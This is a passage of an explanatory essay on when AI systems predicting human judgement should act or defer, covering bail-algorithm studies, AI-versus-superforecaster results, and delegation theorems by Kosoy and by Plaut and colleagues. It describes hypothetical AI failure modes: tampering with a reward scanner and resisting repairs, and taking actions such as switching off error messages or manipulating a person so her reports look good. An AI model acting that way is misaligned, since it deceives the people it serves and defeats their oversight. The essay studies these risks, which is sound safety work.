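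The AI may also have ordinary information that the programmer lacks. After she switches off the error messages, the faults may still appear in a log that she never opens. An AI that reads the log can see the faults accumulate and predict both that she will report 95% and that the program will probably fail.

### What bail decisions show about predictive advantage

Economists have studied these advantages in judges' bail decisions. In New York City, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will not return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released, then simulated the results of following it. Jailing the same number of people as the judges had, but using the algorithm to choose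 them, would have reduced crime by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the algorithm could have reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without any increase in crime.

Since the number in jail stayed the same in the first case, the improvement can't have come from jailing more people. But the judges may have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime in particular or treating racial groups equally. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could do this while reducing racial disparities.

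Another problem is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if the judges had released them. The algorithm can learn only from the defendants who were released, and the judges may have released them for reasons that don't appear in the records. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, since lenient judges release some of the people whom strict judges would have jailed.

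Their comparison still pooled the judges, as if they all wanted and noticed the same things in court. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tested judges individually without assuming this. He checked whether any preferences and private information could make a judge's decisions rational if the judge had accurate beliefs about risk. Without further assumptions, some preferences always could, because preferences that vary enough from one defendant to the next can explain any decision. Rambachan therefore assumes that some facts, such as a history of missing court, affect only the judge's estimate of the risk, while race and age may also affect the judge's preferences.

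A rational judge then releases defendants whose risk seems below some threshold and jails the rest. The threshold can differ between groups, such as younger and older defendants, but within each group the people released must on average be less risky than the people jailed. This is true however much the judge has learned in the courtroom.

To apply the test, we need to know how risky the jailed defendants were, and comparing judges gives an upper limit on that risk. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants with a certain kind of record, and 20 of them miss court. Even if the other ten would all have missed court too, at most 30 in 100 would miss it if all were released. A stricter judge with similar defendants releases 60, of whom nine miss court. That leaves at most 21 of the 40 defendants this judge jailed, or 52.5%, who would have missed court. If the same judge also releases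 people of the same race and age with a worse record, and 60% of them miss court, the judge has released riskier people than the 40 jailed.

Rambachan's 2022 working paper applies this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases, 243,118 in all between 2008 and 2013. Twelve failed. Five still failed after a correction for the number of tests, from which Rambachan concludes that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. These judges behaved as if high-risk and low-risk defendants were more alike than they are. For every judge who failed before the correction, the largest error concerned defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk.

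The model used in the test was only moderately accurate. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who appeared, it ranked the two correctly about 69% of the time. It could still reveal judges' mistakes because they made large errors in cases that even a modest model could distinguish.

The working paper then simulates replacing the judges who failed. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases in the top and bottom fifths never made the outcome worse and improved it by up to 20%, in the worst case compatible with the data. Letting it decide every case usually helped too, but if a needless detention was between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date, it brought no improvement or made the outcome up to 25% worse. Rambachan suggests that the judges knew useful things about defendants in the middle fifths that weren't in the data. An algorithm can therefore correct a judge's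 mistakes in some cases and make worse decisions than the same judge in others.

### AI and human forecasters in 2026

The bail algorithms could predict only one kind of outcome. Forecasting systems built on language models use news and data to estimate probabilities for almost any public question, so researchers can compare them with professional forecasters.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May on questions from data series such as share prices. Other questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-time events. Superforecasters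 still led on these by 80.3 to 75.8 in April, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (Good Judgment, 2026), but by July a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them.

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had last taken part in 2024. The comparison since then has relied on statistical extrapolation, which the Forecasting Research Institute agrees becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

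Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems (bots) answered 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer results and lists the earlier scores.

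| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the totals were close. With so few questions, either group could actually be better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

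Pooling forecasts helped the bots only when the forecasts were good. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered only about the next four months.

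A typical programmer is not a superforecaster, so the best of these systems would quite likely beat her at predicting elections or oil prices. It is less clear whether they would beat her at predicting how her own projects will turn out.

### When the person knows something the AI does not

Suppose the programmer knows who will review each program and the AI doesn't. A lenient colleague reviews a fifth of the programs and passes 70% of them, whether or not the programmer has written tests. A strict colleague reviews the rest and passes 50% if the programmer fixes faults, but only 35% if she writes tests, because writing tests leaves her too little time to finish. She writes tests only for the lenient reviewer.

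The AI sees almost the same record as before. She writes tests for a fifth of her programs, and those pass 70% of the time, while the others pass 50% of the time. But now her policy is sensible, and it gives her a 54% chance of passing overall. If the AI took over and always wrote tests, the programs she would have left untested would pass only 35% of the time, and her overall chance would fall to 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 42%.

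Statisticians call a fact like the reviewer's identity a hidden confounder, because it affects both her choice and the result but is missing from the data. Hospital records can also omit the reason a doctor chose a treatment, and they never contain the result of the treatment the patient didn't get. For such cases, *When to Act and When to Ask* (Ghoummaid and Shalit, 2024) presents a method in which an algorithm either recommends a treatment or leaves the decision to the doctor.

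The method assumes that hidden facts can change the odds of a treatment by at most a factor of Λ. The odds that the programmer writes tests are about 1 to 4. If Λ is 1.5, knowing the hidden facts could move those odds as low as 1 to 6 or as high as 3 to 8. An algorithm can use this limit to calculate the best and worst results each action could have if she always took it.

If we ignore her two rarest actions, a Λ of 1.5 means that always writing tests would give at least a 58% chance and always fixing faults at most 53%, so an AI could recommend tests. If Λ is 2, tests might give only 46% and fixing faults might give 55%, so a cautious AI would leave the choice to her. The record doesn't show which Λ is right. In the story about the two reviewers, no value of Λ is large enough, because the reviewer's identity completely determines her choice.

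A rule of deferring whenever the ranges overlap does not depend on how good the doctor is. Ghoummaid and Shalit also use the results of the doctor's past decisions, so that the algorithm defers more readily where those decisions went well. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the doctor and the algorithm together do better than either alone. Their experiments used wholly or partly artificial data.

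An AI that receives the programmer's reports has an advantage over one that has only hospital records. If she knows that the lenient colleague will do the review, she should report 70% both before and after she writes tests, so the AI can see that the tests added nothing. But this works only if she uses that knowledge when she reports, and the AI still doesn't learn how tests would affect programs that go to the strict reviewer.

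The AI could find out by choosing at random between tests and fixing faults, as in a medical trial. If the true difference were 20 points, about 92 programs would be enough to make that difference twice the typical error of its estimate. But some of her programs would fail because of the experiment.

The AI can't learn about deleting the only copy from her record, which contains no deletions. Ghoummaid and Shalit's method doesn't help either, because it requires every action to have some chance of occurring. Nobody would want to include deletion in a random trial. The AI may know from other people's lost files that deletion is a bad idea, but it has no such evidence about an action that nobody similar has taken.

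### From public questions to one person's life

Most forecasting tests measure predictions of what will happen, but an AI deciding whether to act needs to predict what will happen if it acts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes an earlier test in which the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another occurs. AI systems at the time did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

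Even a correct conditional forecast may not be enough to act on. In the story about the two reviewers, a forecast that programs with tests will pass 70% of the time would be right as long as the person decides when to write tests, but the chance would fall to 42% if the AI wrote them every time. An AI could have an excellent record on conditional questions without accounting for this difference.

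There is also less information about one person's life than about an election. Journalists write about elections and thousands of people forecast them, but nobody publishes anything about whether the programmer should spend Tuesday writing tests. Good Judgment argues that AI has its largest advantage where there are long series of historical data and results arrive quickly. Her weekly reviews are a little like that, but a decision to change careers isn't, since she may make it once and take several years to learn whether it was right.

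People aren't always good at predicting what will suit them, either, as Ellis and Huang's lottery players and Liang and colleagues' shoppers showed. But neither experiment included an AI's predictions of how satisfied these people would be, and the forecasting tournaments didn't cover satisfaction. Researchers could measure an AI's advantage directly by asking both the person and the AI, before each decision, how she will judge it later. They could then score both forecasts against what she says and, separately, against what happened.

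## When to hand over the choice to avoid irreversible mistakes

The programmer's record contains no deletions, so an AI that learned by trial and error would have to delete the only copy of her program to find out what happens. Deletion is a trap, because no later action can bring the program back. An AI that delegates can learn which actions are safe without trying the dangerous ones itself.

### Why trial and error fails

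Kosoy illustrates the problem with two possible worlds. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 every round, but taking action b even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the effects of a and b are swapped. Before its first action, the AI has no evidence about which world it is in. If it starts with a, it loses everything in the second world, and if it starts with b, it loses everything in the first. Tossing a coin loses half the reward on average in either world. More time doesn't help, because the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

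*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and describes how most learning theory avoids it. Many proofs assume that the AI can recover from every mistake, or that the world resets from time to time, as a video game does. Others compare the AI only with the best policy available from its current situation. By that measure, an AI that deletes the program on its first day performs perfectly from the second day on, because nothing it does then can matter.

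Algorithms that rely on such assumptions often keep trying actions at random. If an AI picks one of the programmer's four options at random in 1% of its decisions, it deletes the program in 0.25% of them, and has a 92% chance of deleting it at least once in 1,000 decisions. But an AI that treats every untried action as a possible trap may never do anything useful, which Kosoy called "Bayesian paranoia" in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

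Someone who knows the world can solve the two-action problem in one round. If the AI delegates the choice and she takes action a, it learns that a is safe without trying b. To infer this, the AI has to assume that she would not have chosen a trap, and theories of delegation differ mainly in how much they assume about her.

### The delegation rule

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor knows how the world works and what the reward is. The AI starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. Each hypothesis describes how the world responds to actions, what the reward is and how the advisor chooses. In each round, the AI does the following.

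1. For each hypothesis, it calculates how much value each action would give up compared with the best action. It averages these losses over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.
2. If the smallest of these expected losses is below a threshold, it takes that action. Otherwise, it delegates.
3. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened next, including the advisor's choice if there was one. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
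4. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

If P(k) is the current probability of hypothesis k, the expected loss of action a is

Σₖ P(k) [Vₖ − Qₖ(a)],

where Vₖ is the value of the current situation under the best policy if k is true, and Qₖ(a) is the value of taking a first and then following the best policy.

The thresholds depend on two numbers, one of which is the planning horizon, t, which sets how far ahead the AI looks. The AI multiplies a reward n rounds ahead by e^(−n/t), so roughly the next t rounds account for most of the total. Values run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the highest possible reward in every round. A trap can therefore lower the value by up to 1, while wasting a single round lowers it by about 1/t.

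The other number, β, measures how reliably the advisor avoids losses, much as in the Boltzmann model. An action that loses value x is at most e^(−βx) times as likely as her most likely action, so her most likely action must be a best one. She may often make small mistakes but hardly ever makes large ones. The AI delegates when every action has an expected loss of at least 1/(βt^(1/3)), and it drops hypotheses once their probability falls to 1/t^(1/3) or below.

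The condition on β also removes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, but only by assumption. Someone who always did what she least wanted would violate the condition, so none of the AI's hypotheses describes such a person.

### An example with three actions

Kosoy explained the rule to a commenter with an example in which an AI has three actions. One is a trap, after which the reward is 0 forever. A harmless action earns 0 this round and changes nothing, and a rewarding action earns 1. The AI doesn't know which is which, so it has six hypotheses, one for each way to match the actions to these effects.

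Suppose t is 10,000 and β is t^(3/4), or 1,000. The trap loses 1 in value, so the advisor takes it with probability at most e^(−1000), which is practically zero. The harmless action loses only 1/10,000, so the advisor can be about 90% (e^(−0.1)) as likely to take it as the rewarding one. She may therefore take the rewarding action only 52.5% of the time and the harmless one 47.5%. An AI that always delegates would then earn 52.5% of the possible value.

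Suppose the actions are A, B and C, and the AI starts with equal probabilities. It delegates, and the advisor takes A. This practically rules out the two hypotheses in which A is the trap, and the probability that A is the rewarding action rises from a third to 52.5%. Once the advisor has also taken B, the AI knows that C is the trap. The AI takes far longer to learn whether A or B earns the reward, because the advisor takes them almost equally often and the AI can't see the reward.

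A simple learner could delegate until the more frequent action was ahead by two standard errors, and always take that action afterwards. With β still equal to t^(3/4), it would need roughly the following numbers of rounds.

| Planning horizon | Value if the AI always delegates | Rounds delegated before it acts | Value if it then takes the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 52.5% | 1,600 | 93% |
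| 100 million | 50.25% | 160,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 trillion | 50.025% | 16 million | Over 99.99% |

The learner has about a 2% chance of settling on the harmless action by mistake, but it can reduce this by delegating for more rounds. With a horizon of 100 million rounds, delegating nine times as often would cut the chance to about one in a billion and still use only 1.4% of the horizon. As the horizon grows, a learner can therefore approach the full value, while an AI that always delegates may get little more than half of it.

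Under Kosoy's rule, whether the AI delegates also depends on how bad a mistake would be. With a horizon of a trillion, β is a billion and the threshold is 10^(−13). Taking the harmless action instead of the rewarding one loses 10^(−12), so the AI can act once it is 90% sure which is which. Taking the trap loses 1, so even a one-in-ten-trillion chance that an action was the trap would make the AI delegate. Probabilities that small could keep it delegating forever, so it drops hypotheses with a probability below 1/10,000. With N equally likely hypotheses, the chance that it ever drops the true one is at most (N − 1)/t^(1/3), or 0.05% here.

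### Balancing two kinds of loss

The AI loses value both when it acts on imperfect knowledge and when it delegates to an imperfect advisor. Lowering the threshold reduces the loss from acting but makes the AI delegate more often. A commenter on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that Kosoy's threshold balances the two losses. To see why, suppose the threshold is 1/(βt^c), with c still to be chosen.

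When the AI acts alone, its expected loss each round is below the threshold of 1/(βt^c). Over about t rounds, its total expected loss is at most t^(1−c)/β.

When the AI delegates, its expected loss is about 1/β per round. The advisor's probability of taking an action with loss x is at most e^(−βx), so that action adds at most xe^(−βx) to the expected loss. This bound is small when x is small or large, and it never exceeds 1/(eβ).

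The total loss also depends on how often the AI delegates. It delegates only when every action has a substantial expected loss, which means that its hypotheses imply different best actions. Those hypotheses then also predict different choices by the advisor, so the AI learns something from her choice. Kosoy proves that the average amount of information is at least proportional to (β × threshold)², which equals 1/t^(2c). The AI's initial uncertainty is limited (ln N for N equally likely hypotheses), so it can delegate only about t^(2c) times before it has nothing left to learn. Its total loss from delegating is therefore at most about t^(2c)/β.

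The two losses grow at the same rate when 1 − c = 2c, which gives c = 1/3. The AI then delegates in about t^(2/3) rounds, and each kind of loss is about t^(2/3)/β. If c were 1/2, the bound would allow the AI to delegate in nearly every round. If c were 1/4, the AI would delegate less but could lose t^(3/4)/β by acting too soon.

The total loss shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). If β were exactly t^(2/3), the threshold would be 1/t, and losses of that size over t rounds could add up to the entire value.

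Kosoy's full bound on the number of delegated rounds is about 20k² ln N × t^(2/3), where k is the number of actions, N is the number of hypotheses and t is the total number of rounds. For three actions and six hypotheses, this is 323 × t^(2/3), which is less than t only if there are more than 34 million rounds. For a trillion rounds, the bound is about 3% of them, although the simple learner needed to delegate only 0.0016%. A trillion rounds would take about 32,000 years at one decision a second. The theorem shows how the need for help falls in the long run, but it gives no useful estimate of how often an AI would have to interrupt a programmer over a week.

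### How careful the advisor has to be

A commenter asked how delegation could be safe if the advisor always has some chance of falling into a trap. Kosoy replied that the advisor's policy, like the AI's, depends on the planning horizon, and that the advisor's chance of falling into a trap has to be smaller when the horizon is longer.

Real people may not become more careful in this way. Suppose the programmer had a fixed one-in-a-million chance of deleting the program at each decision. If an AI with a horizon of a billion rounds delegated a million decisions to her, the chance that she would delete the program at some point would be 63%.

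The condition is easier to meet for small losses. Suppose the reward depends only on the latest action and its result, and a person responds to differences in immediate reward with constant sensitivity. Each round contributes only 1/t of the total value, so her β is proportional to t, which is more than the theorem requires. But such a world has no traps, because no action affects later rewards.

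The same commenter suggested that an AI would always ask for help if it thought there was any chance of an infinitely bad result. Kosoy's setting has no infinitely bad results, because rewards have a limit and later ones count for less. The AI can lose at most all the remaining value in a trap, so it can accept a small enough risk of one. The theorem can also include a penalty for each interruption.

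The theorem also requires one of the AI's hypotheses to be true. The list can be infinite, as long as it is countable (the AI could number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on), because the AI can consider more of them as the horizon grows. But if they are all false, more evidence makes the AI confident in whichever one fits best. If, for instance, every hypothesis implied that the programmer's most common action is her best one, the AI would stop delegating and always fix faults, and her chance of passing would fall from 53.7% to 50%.

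### An advisor who has only beliefs

Nobody knows exactly how the world works, so Kosoy also considered an advisor who has only beliefs about it. The condition on β then applies to the values the advisor expects, which may differ from the true ones.

The programmer fails the original condition because her best action is not her most common one, but she meets this version. Before she acts, she gives fixing faults a 56% chance of success and writing tests 46%. Writing tests therefore seems 10 points worse to her, and she does it about a quarter as often as fixing faults, which is consistent with any β up to 13.7. Switching off the error messages seems 30 points worse than fixing faults, and how often she does it is consistent with any β up to 14.6.

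Kosoy's corollary shows that the AI's results approach the best possible given the advisor's beliefs if the AI starts by treating those beliefs as calibrated. This means that if she gives one description of the world a 30% probability, the AI must also give it 30% once it knows her beliefs. The advisor must also revise her beliefs correctly as evidence comes in, which the programmer may not do.

An AI that acts optimally according to a person's beliefs can still miss good opportunities. Suppose she thinks a new tool has a 10% chance of wiping the project, and considers that too risky. If the only way to find out whether the tool is safe is to use it, an AI that acts on her belief will never use it, even if it is harmless.

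Her belief about tests is easier to correct. If she writes tests and they don't help, she may fail one review, but she can go back to fixing faults the next week. A second corollary covers cases like this. If an AI could learn to act well in every world she considers possible, without first having to risk a trap, its results approach the best possible in the true world, as long as she gives that world some probability. The AI can therefore correct her mistakes about recoverable losses by seeing what happens, but her mistakes about traps can be permanent.

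According to Kosoy, this limit is unavoidable. An action might be a trap in one world and essential for success in another, with no way to tell the two worlds apart until someone takes that action. No AI can then guarantee a good result in both. Developers can still try to make an AI do as well as their own knowledge allows, and delegation lets them pass on knowledge they couldn't write down.

### Delegating only to learn what is safe

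In the earlier theorem, the AI has to learn from the advisor both which actions are dangerous and which are best. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) lets the AI see the reward, so it can learn for itself which of the safe actions is best.

The advisor then only has to be "sane", meaning that she avoids traps and takes a nearly optimal action with probability above some fixed number ε. The programmer meets this condition for any ε below 20%, as long as switching off the error messages causes nothing worse than one failed review among many.

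If the advisor in the three-action example takes the harmless and rewarding actions equally often, the AI will see both after three delegated rounds on average. The AI can then try each, see which one earns the reward and keep taking it. When the AI could not see the reward, it needed at least 1,600 rounds.

However, this theorem is narrower. It leaves out the problem of inferring what a person wants, and it covers only worlds with finitely many states, though Kosoy expected the result to extend to many, but not all, other worlds. The bound on the total loss also grows faster, as t^(3/4) instead of t^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is 3.2% of the possible reward instead of 1%.

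The algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper keeps a list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves.

1. The AI divides time into short intervals. At the start of each one, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current probabilities, and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on its list gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the AI takes it. Otherwise, it delegates.
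3. It updates the probabilities and drops hypotheses that have become unlikely. If it drops the one it was following, it takes any action that passes the safety check until the interval ends, and delegates if there is none.

If every constant were 1, an AI with a horizon of 100 million rounds would use intervals of about 100 rounds, delegate about 100 times and lose about 1% of the value. The actual constants are much larger. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who takes a best action 20% of the time, the bound on the loss rises to at least 67% and the number of delegations rises to about 31,000, which is still only 0.03% of the rounds. The paper leaves one other constant unspecified.

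An AI can use this method to do much better than its advisor, because it needs her only to find out which actions are safe. If every action is safe, the advisor can choose completely at random and still count as sane. Always delegating to her would then earn an average reward, but the AI can learn which action is best and take it every time.

### When no situation repeats

In a world with finitely many states, an AI can eventually ask for help in each one. But the programmer's situations seldom repeat exactly, so an AI has to judge whether a new one is similar enough to an old one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem for an AI whose only aim is to avoid disaster.

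In each round, the AI either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round. Multiplying these probabilities over all the rounds gives the chance of survival. The AI never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions. The paper measures the AI's regret by how much lower its chance of survival is than the mentor's.

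Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by n numbers, such as the length of the program and the days left before the review, so that they can measure the distance between two situations. They assume that advice from one situation works almost as well in a nearby one. If the AI is in situation x but does what the mentor would do in x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. They call this assumption local generalization.

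This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an AI that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and the right action in one section gives no clue about the right action in the next.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, two possible actions, a million rounds and an L of 1. An AI that can ask only 100 times has to guess in nearly all the sections and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on average, but the AI takes about half a million of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about four in a million.

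The AI can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, by standard mathematical measures of complexity. The algorithm keeps a running guess about the mentor's policy and usually acts on that guess. It asks for help at random from time to time to improve the guess. It also asks when a situation is unfamiliar, meaning far from every earlier situation in which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor took the action it now proposes. Learning the policy keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small. As the number of rounds grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the AI asks approach zero.

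The 2025 paper extends this to an AI that also has to earn rewards in a world with traps. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor in every world that fits their assumptions, it also earns nearly as much reward. It must be safe in every such world because an AI can stay safe in one particular world and still earn little. With n = 1, the AI's additional risk of an irreversible mistake over t rounds is about t^(−1/4). The AI can lose at most t rounds of reward from such a mistake, so the expected loss is about t^(3/4).

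| Work | What the helper has to do | Comparison | Bound after t rounds | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Take a best action most often and traps almost never | Best policy | Reward loss of t^(2/3) | t^(2/3) |
| Kosoy, 2019 | Avoid traps and sometimes take a best action | Best policy | Reward loss of t^(3/4) | t^(1/4) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Mentor | Additional risk of catastrophe of t^(−1/(2n+1)) | t^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
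| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Mentor | Reward loss of t^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | t^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The first bound on reward loss also assumes that β grows in proportion to t.

The last two theorems give weaker guarantees when situations are complicated. If one number can describe a situation, the 2025 bound limits requests to about 3% of a million rounds. If it takes ten numbers, the limit is 53%, and it would take 10²² rounds to fall below 10%. Plaut and colleagues explain that the AI has to ask about enough situations to cover the whole space, and suggest that giving it examples beforehand could help a great deal. They also acknowledge that the algorithm is too slow for practical use and needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody has.

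They avoid Kosoy's Bayesian method because it requires a list of possible worlds that includes the true one, and updating the probabilities is usually impractical unless the list is short. Their own method also requires a list that includes the truth, but the list is of possible mentor policies and can be infinite.

The two approaches also give different guarantees when the AI could do better than the person. Kosoy's 2019 theorem compares the AI with the best policy, so the AI can improve on an advisor who is safe but mediocre. Plaut and colleagues compare it with the mentor. If the programmer always fixed faults, an AI that learned to do the same would have no regret by their measure, even though writing tests would raise her chance of passing by 20 points.

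Some researchers aim only to copy the person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator that can query a demonstrator and starts with some probability for each policy the demonstrator might have. Both the demonstrator's behaviour and the world's responses can depend on everything that has happened so far, so situations don't have to repeat. Developers set a number α between 0 and 1. A lower α makes the imitator resemble the demonstrator more closely, but also makes it keep querying for longer.

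### When the person is not safe either

An AI can't learn to avoid traps from an advisor who falls into them. Kosoy acknowledged in 2017 that requiring a sane advisor was unrealistic and made the theory unsuitable for studying how AI might prevent catastrophes, since the advisor must already be able to avoid them all. In its 2019 announcement, MIRI mentions a variant in which the AI can deal with catastrophes that the advisor could not handle alone. Plaut and colleagues think that any high-stakes use of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to use AI there.

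People also take risks that are tolerable only because they take them rarely. The programmer switches off the error messages in 1% of her decisions. Suppose that each time she does, there is a 1% chance that an unseen fault will destroy all her work, including the backups. Her risk is then one in 10,000 per decision. If an AI assumed she was sane and saw her do this once, it would conclude that the action was safe. If the action also brought a quick reward, the AI might take it every time and raise the risk to one in 100 per decision.

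In Kosoy's 2021 proposal, the AI also has access to the person's estimate of how likely she is to fail soon. It could then learn that she considers an action dangerous even though she sometimes takes it, as long as the action doesn't distort her estimate.

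## When an action can distort the person's later judgement

Once an AI can predict how a person will judge each action afterwards, it could take the action it predicts she will judge best. She would benefit from hindsight in advance, and nobody would have to write down what she wants.

The argument that such a rule is safe starts from the dangers of ordinary reinforcement learning. If developers measure happiness with a brain scanner and train an AI to raise the reading, a capable AI may tamper with the scanner and resist repairs, which would lower the reading. A system trained only to answer questions correctly has no reward to protect. Developers could ask it for the best action in the current situation and carry out the answer. Since people wrote most of its training data, it would in effect predict which action people will consider best in hindsight. Supporters argue that following this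 prediction is no more dangerous than letting people make the decisions.

The argument requires a predictor that doesn't try to make its own predictions come true. Its supporters propose a test with a pack of cards. Someone asks the system whether the next card she puts on the table will be a heart. She tells it that she will put down the queen of hearts if it answers "yes" and a random card if it answers "no". A system that tries to be right should answer "yes", because that guarantees a correct answer. A system that only predicts should answer "no", because three quarters of the cards are not hearts.

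But a system that only predicts may also answer "yes". If it assigns probability p to answering "yes", the chance of a heart is p + (1 − p)/4, which is more than half whenever p is more than a third. So whichever answer the system expects to give is the correct prediction.

The same thing happens when a programmer follows an AI's prediction about her own judgement. If the AI predicts that she will be glad she switched off the error messages, she switches them off, grows confident and is glad. If it predicts that she will be glad she wrote tests, she writes them and is glad. Either prediction would come true, and a predictor without goals has no reason to choose the one that is better for her.

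Supporters of the approach acknowledge this problem. They suggest using games the system could win honestly or by exploiting a bug, and training it only on the honest wins. Several earlier versions of the system, and perhaps a person, would have to agree on each new example, so that errors didn't accumulate from one version to the next. This might help, but the system would have to generalize from a limited set of examples to every other way of misleading someone.

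### Why better predictions don't help

In the four-action example, an AI that chooses the action with the highest predicted report switches off the error messages, and the programmer's true chance of passing falls from 53.7% to 20%.

The AI's prediction that she will report 95% is perfect. A less capable AI that had never seen her switch off the messages might not know how doing so affects her report, and would write tests instead.

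Kosoy calls such events corruption, because after them a person's reports no longer track her real prospects. For example, someone may manipulate her or hack the channel through which she reports. Byrnes gives the example of a cannabis brownie that makes a person much more optimistic about her task and much less likely to complete it. An AI that didn't know what brownies do would avoid them in case they were a trap. The danger arises when an AI knows exactly what they do and judges them by how optimistic they will make her.

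Friday's review would reveal the programmer's mistake, and the AI could learn from the results of reviews instead of from her reports. But this isn't possible for every task. Kosoy's example is building a defence against hostile AI, which someone might have only one chance to do. The person's judgement can also stay corrupted after the task ends. If an AI persuades the programmer that a failed project was a success, asking her again later won't help.

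The AI's questions can distort her judgement too. In an earlier proposal called dialogic reinforcement learning, Kosoy had the AI learn by asking the user questions, and treated each question as a possible means of manipulation. The AI's answers carry a similar risk. If she asks what might happen in ten years, a detailed description of that future could include something that would manipulate her.

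### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy's Hippocratic principle compares the AI with leaving the person to act alone. For a list of possible universes, we can write it as

Σₖ P(k) × max(0, Hₖ(T) − Aₖ(T)) ≤ δ, for every T.

The symbols mean the following.

- k is one possible universe. It specifies how the world responds to actions, what the person would do and what she values.
- P(k) is the probability that the AI gives to universe k at the start.
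- T is the event at which we measure the result, such as the end of Friday. It can be any event that is certain to happen whoever acts.
- Hₖ(T) is the average value at T in universe k if the person acts alone.
- Aₖ(T) is the average value at T in universe k if the AI follows its own policy, which may include letting her act.
- δ is a small number, the largest average loss that the principle allows.

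The formula uses the AI's probabilities for the universes, but it measures the value in each universe from the person's point of view, using her beliefs. If she has been corrupted, her opinion is no longer a good measure of value, so Kosoy counts corruption as failing the task.

Because of the "max", gains in one universe can't offset losses in another. Suppose the AI would raise the programmer's chance by 30 points in one universe and lower it by 10 in another, and the two universes are equally likely. It would help her by 10 points on average, but the formula counts only the loss, which averages 5 points. If δ is 1 point, the AI has to find out more or let her decide.

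Relying on the programmer's point of view can also rule out good actions. Just after the AI has written tests, she may still put her chance of success at 46%, because she hasn't seen them work. On a strict reading, T can be that moment, and the AI would then count as having made things worse.

Kosoy motivates the principle with a choice between running an existing Hippocratic AI and continuing to think about other designs. The person could continue thinking without the AI, so the principle implies that running it is at least as good as doing so. An AI that always lets her act satisfies the principle but is useless. Kosoy therefore defines a Hippocratic AI as one that satisfies the principle and, within that constraint, does as well as it can by the person's values, as far as it can estimate them.

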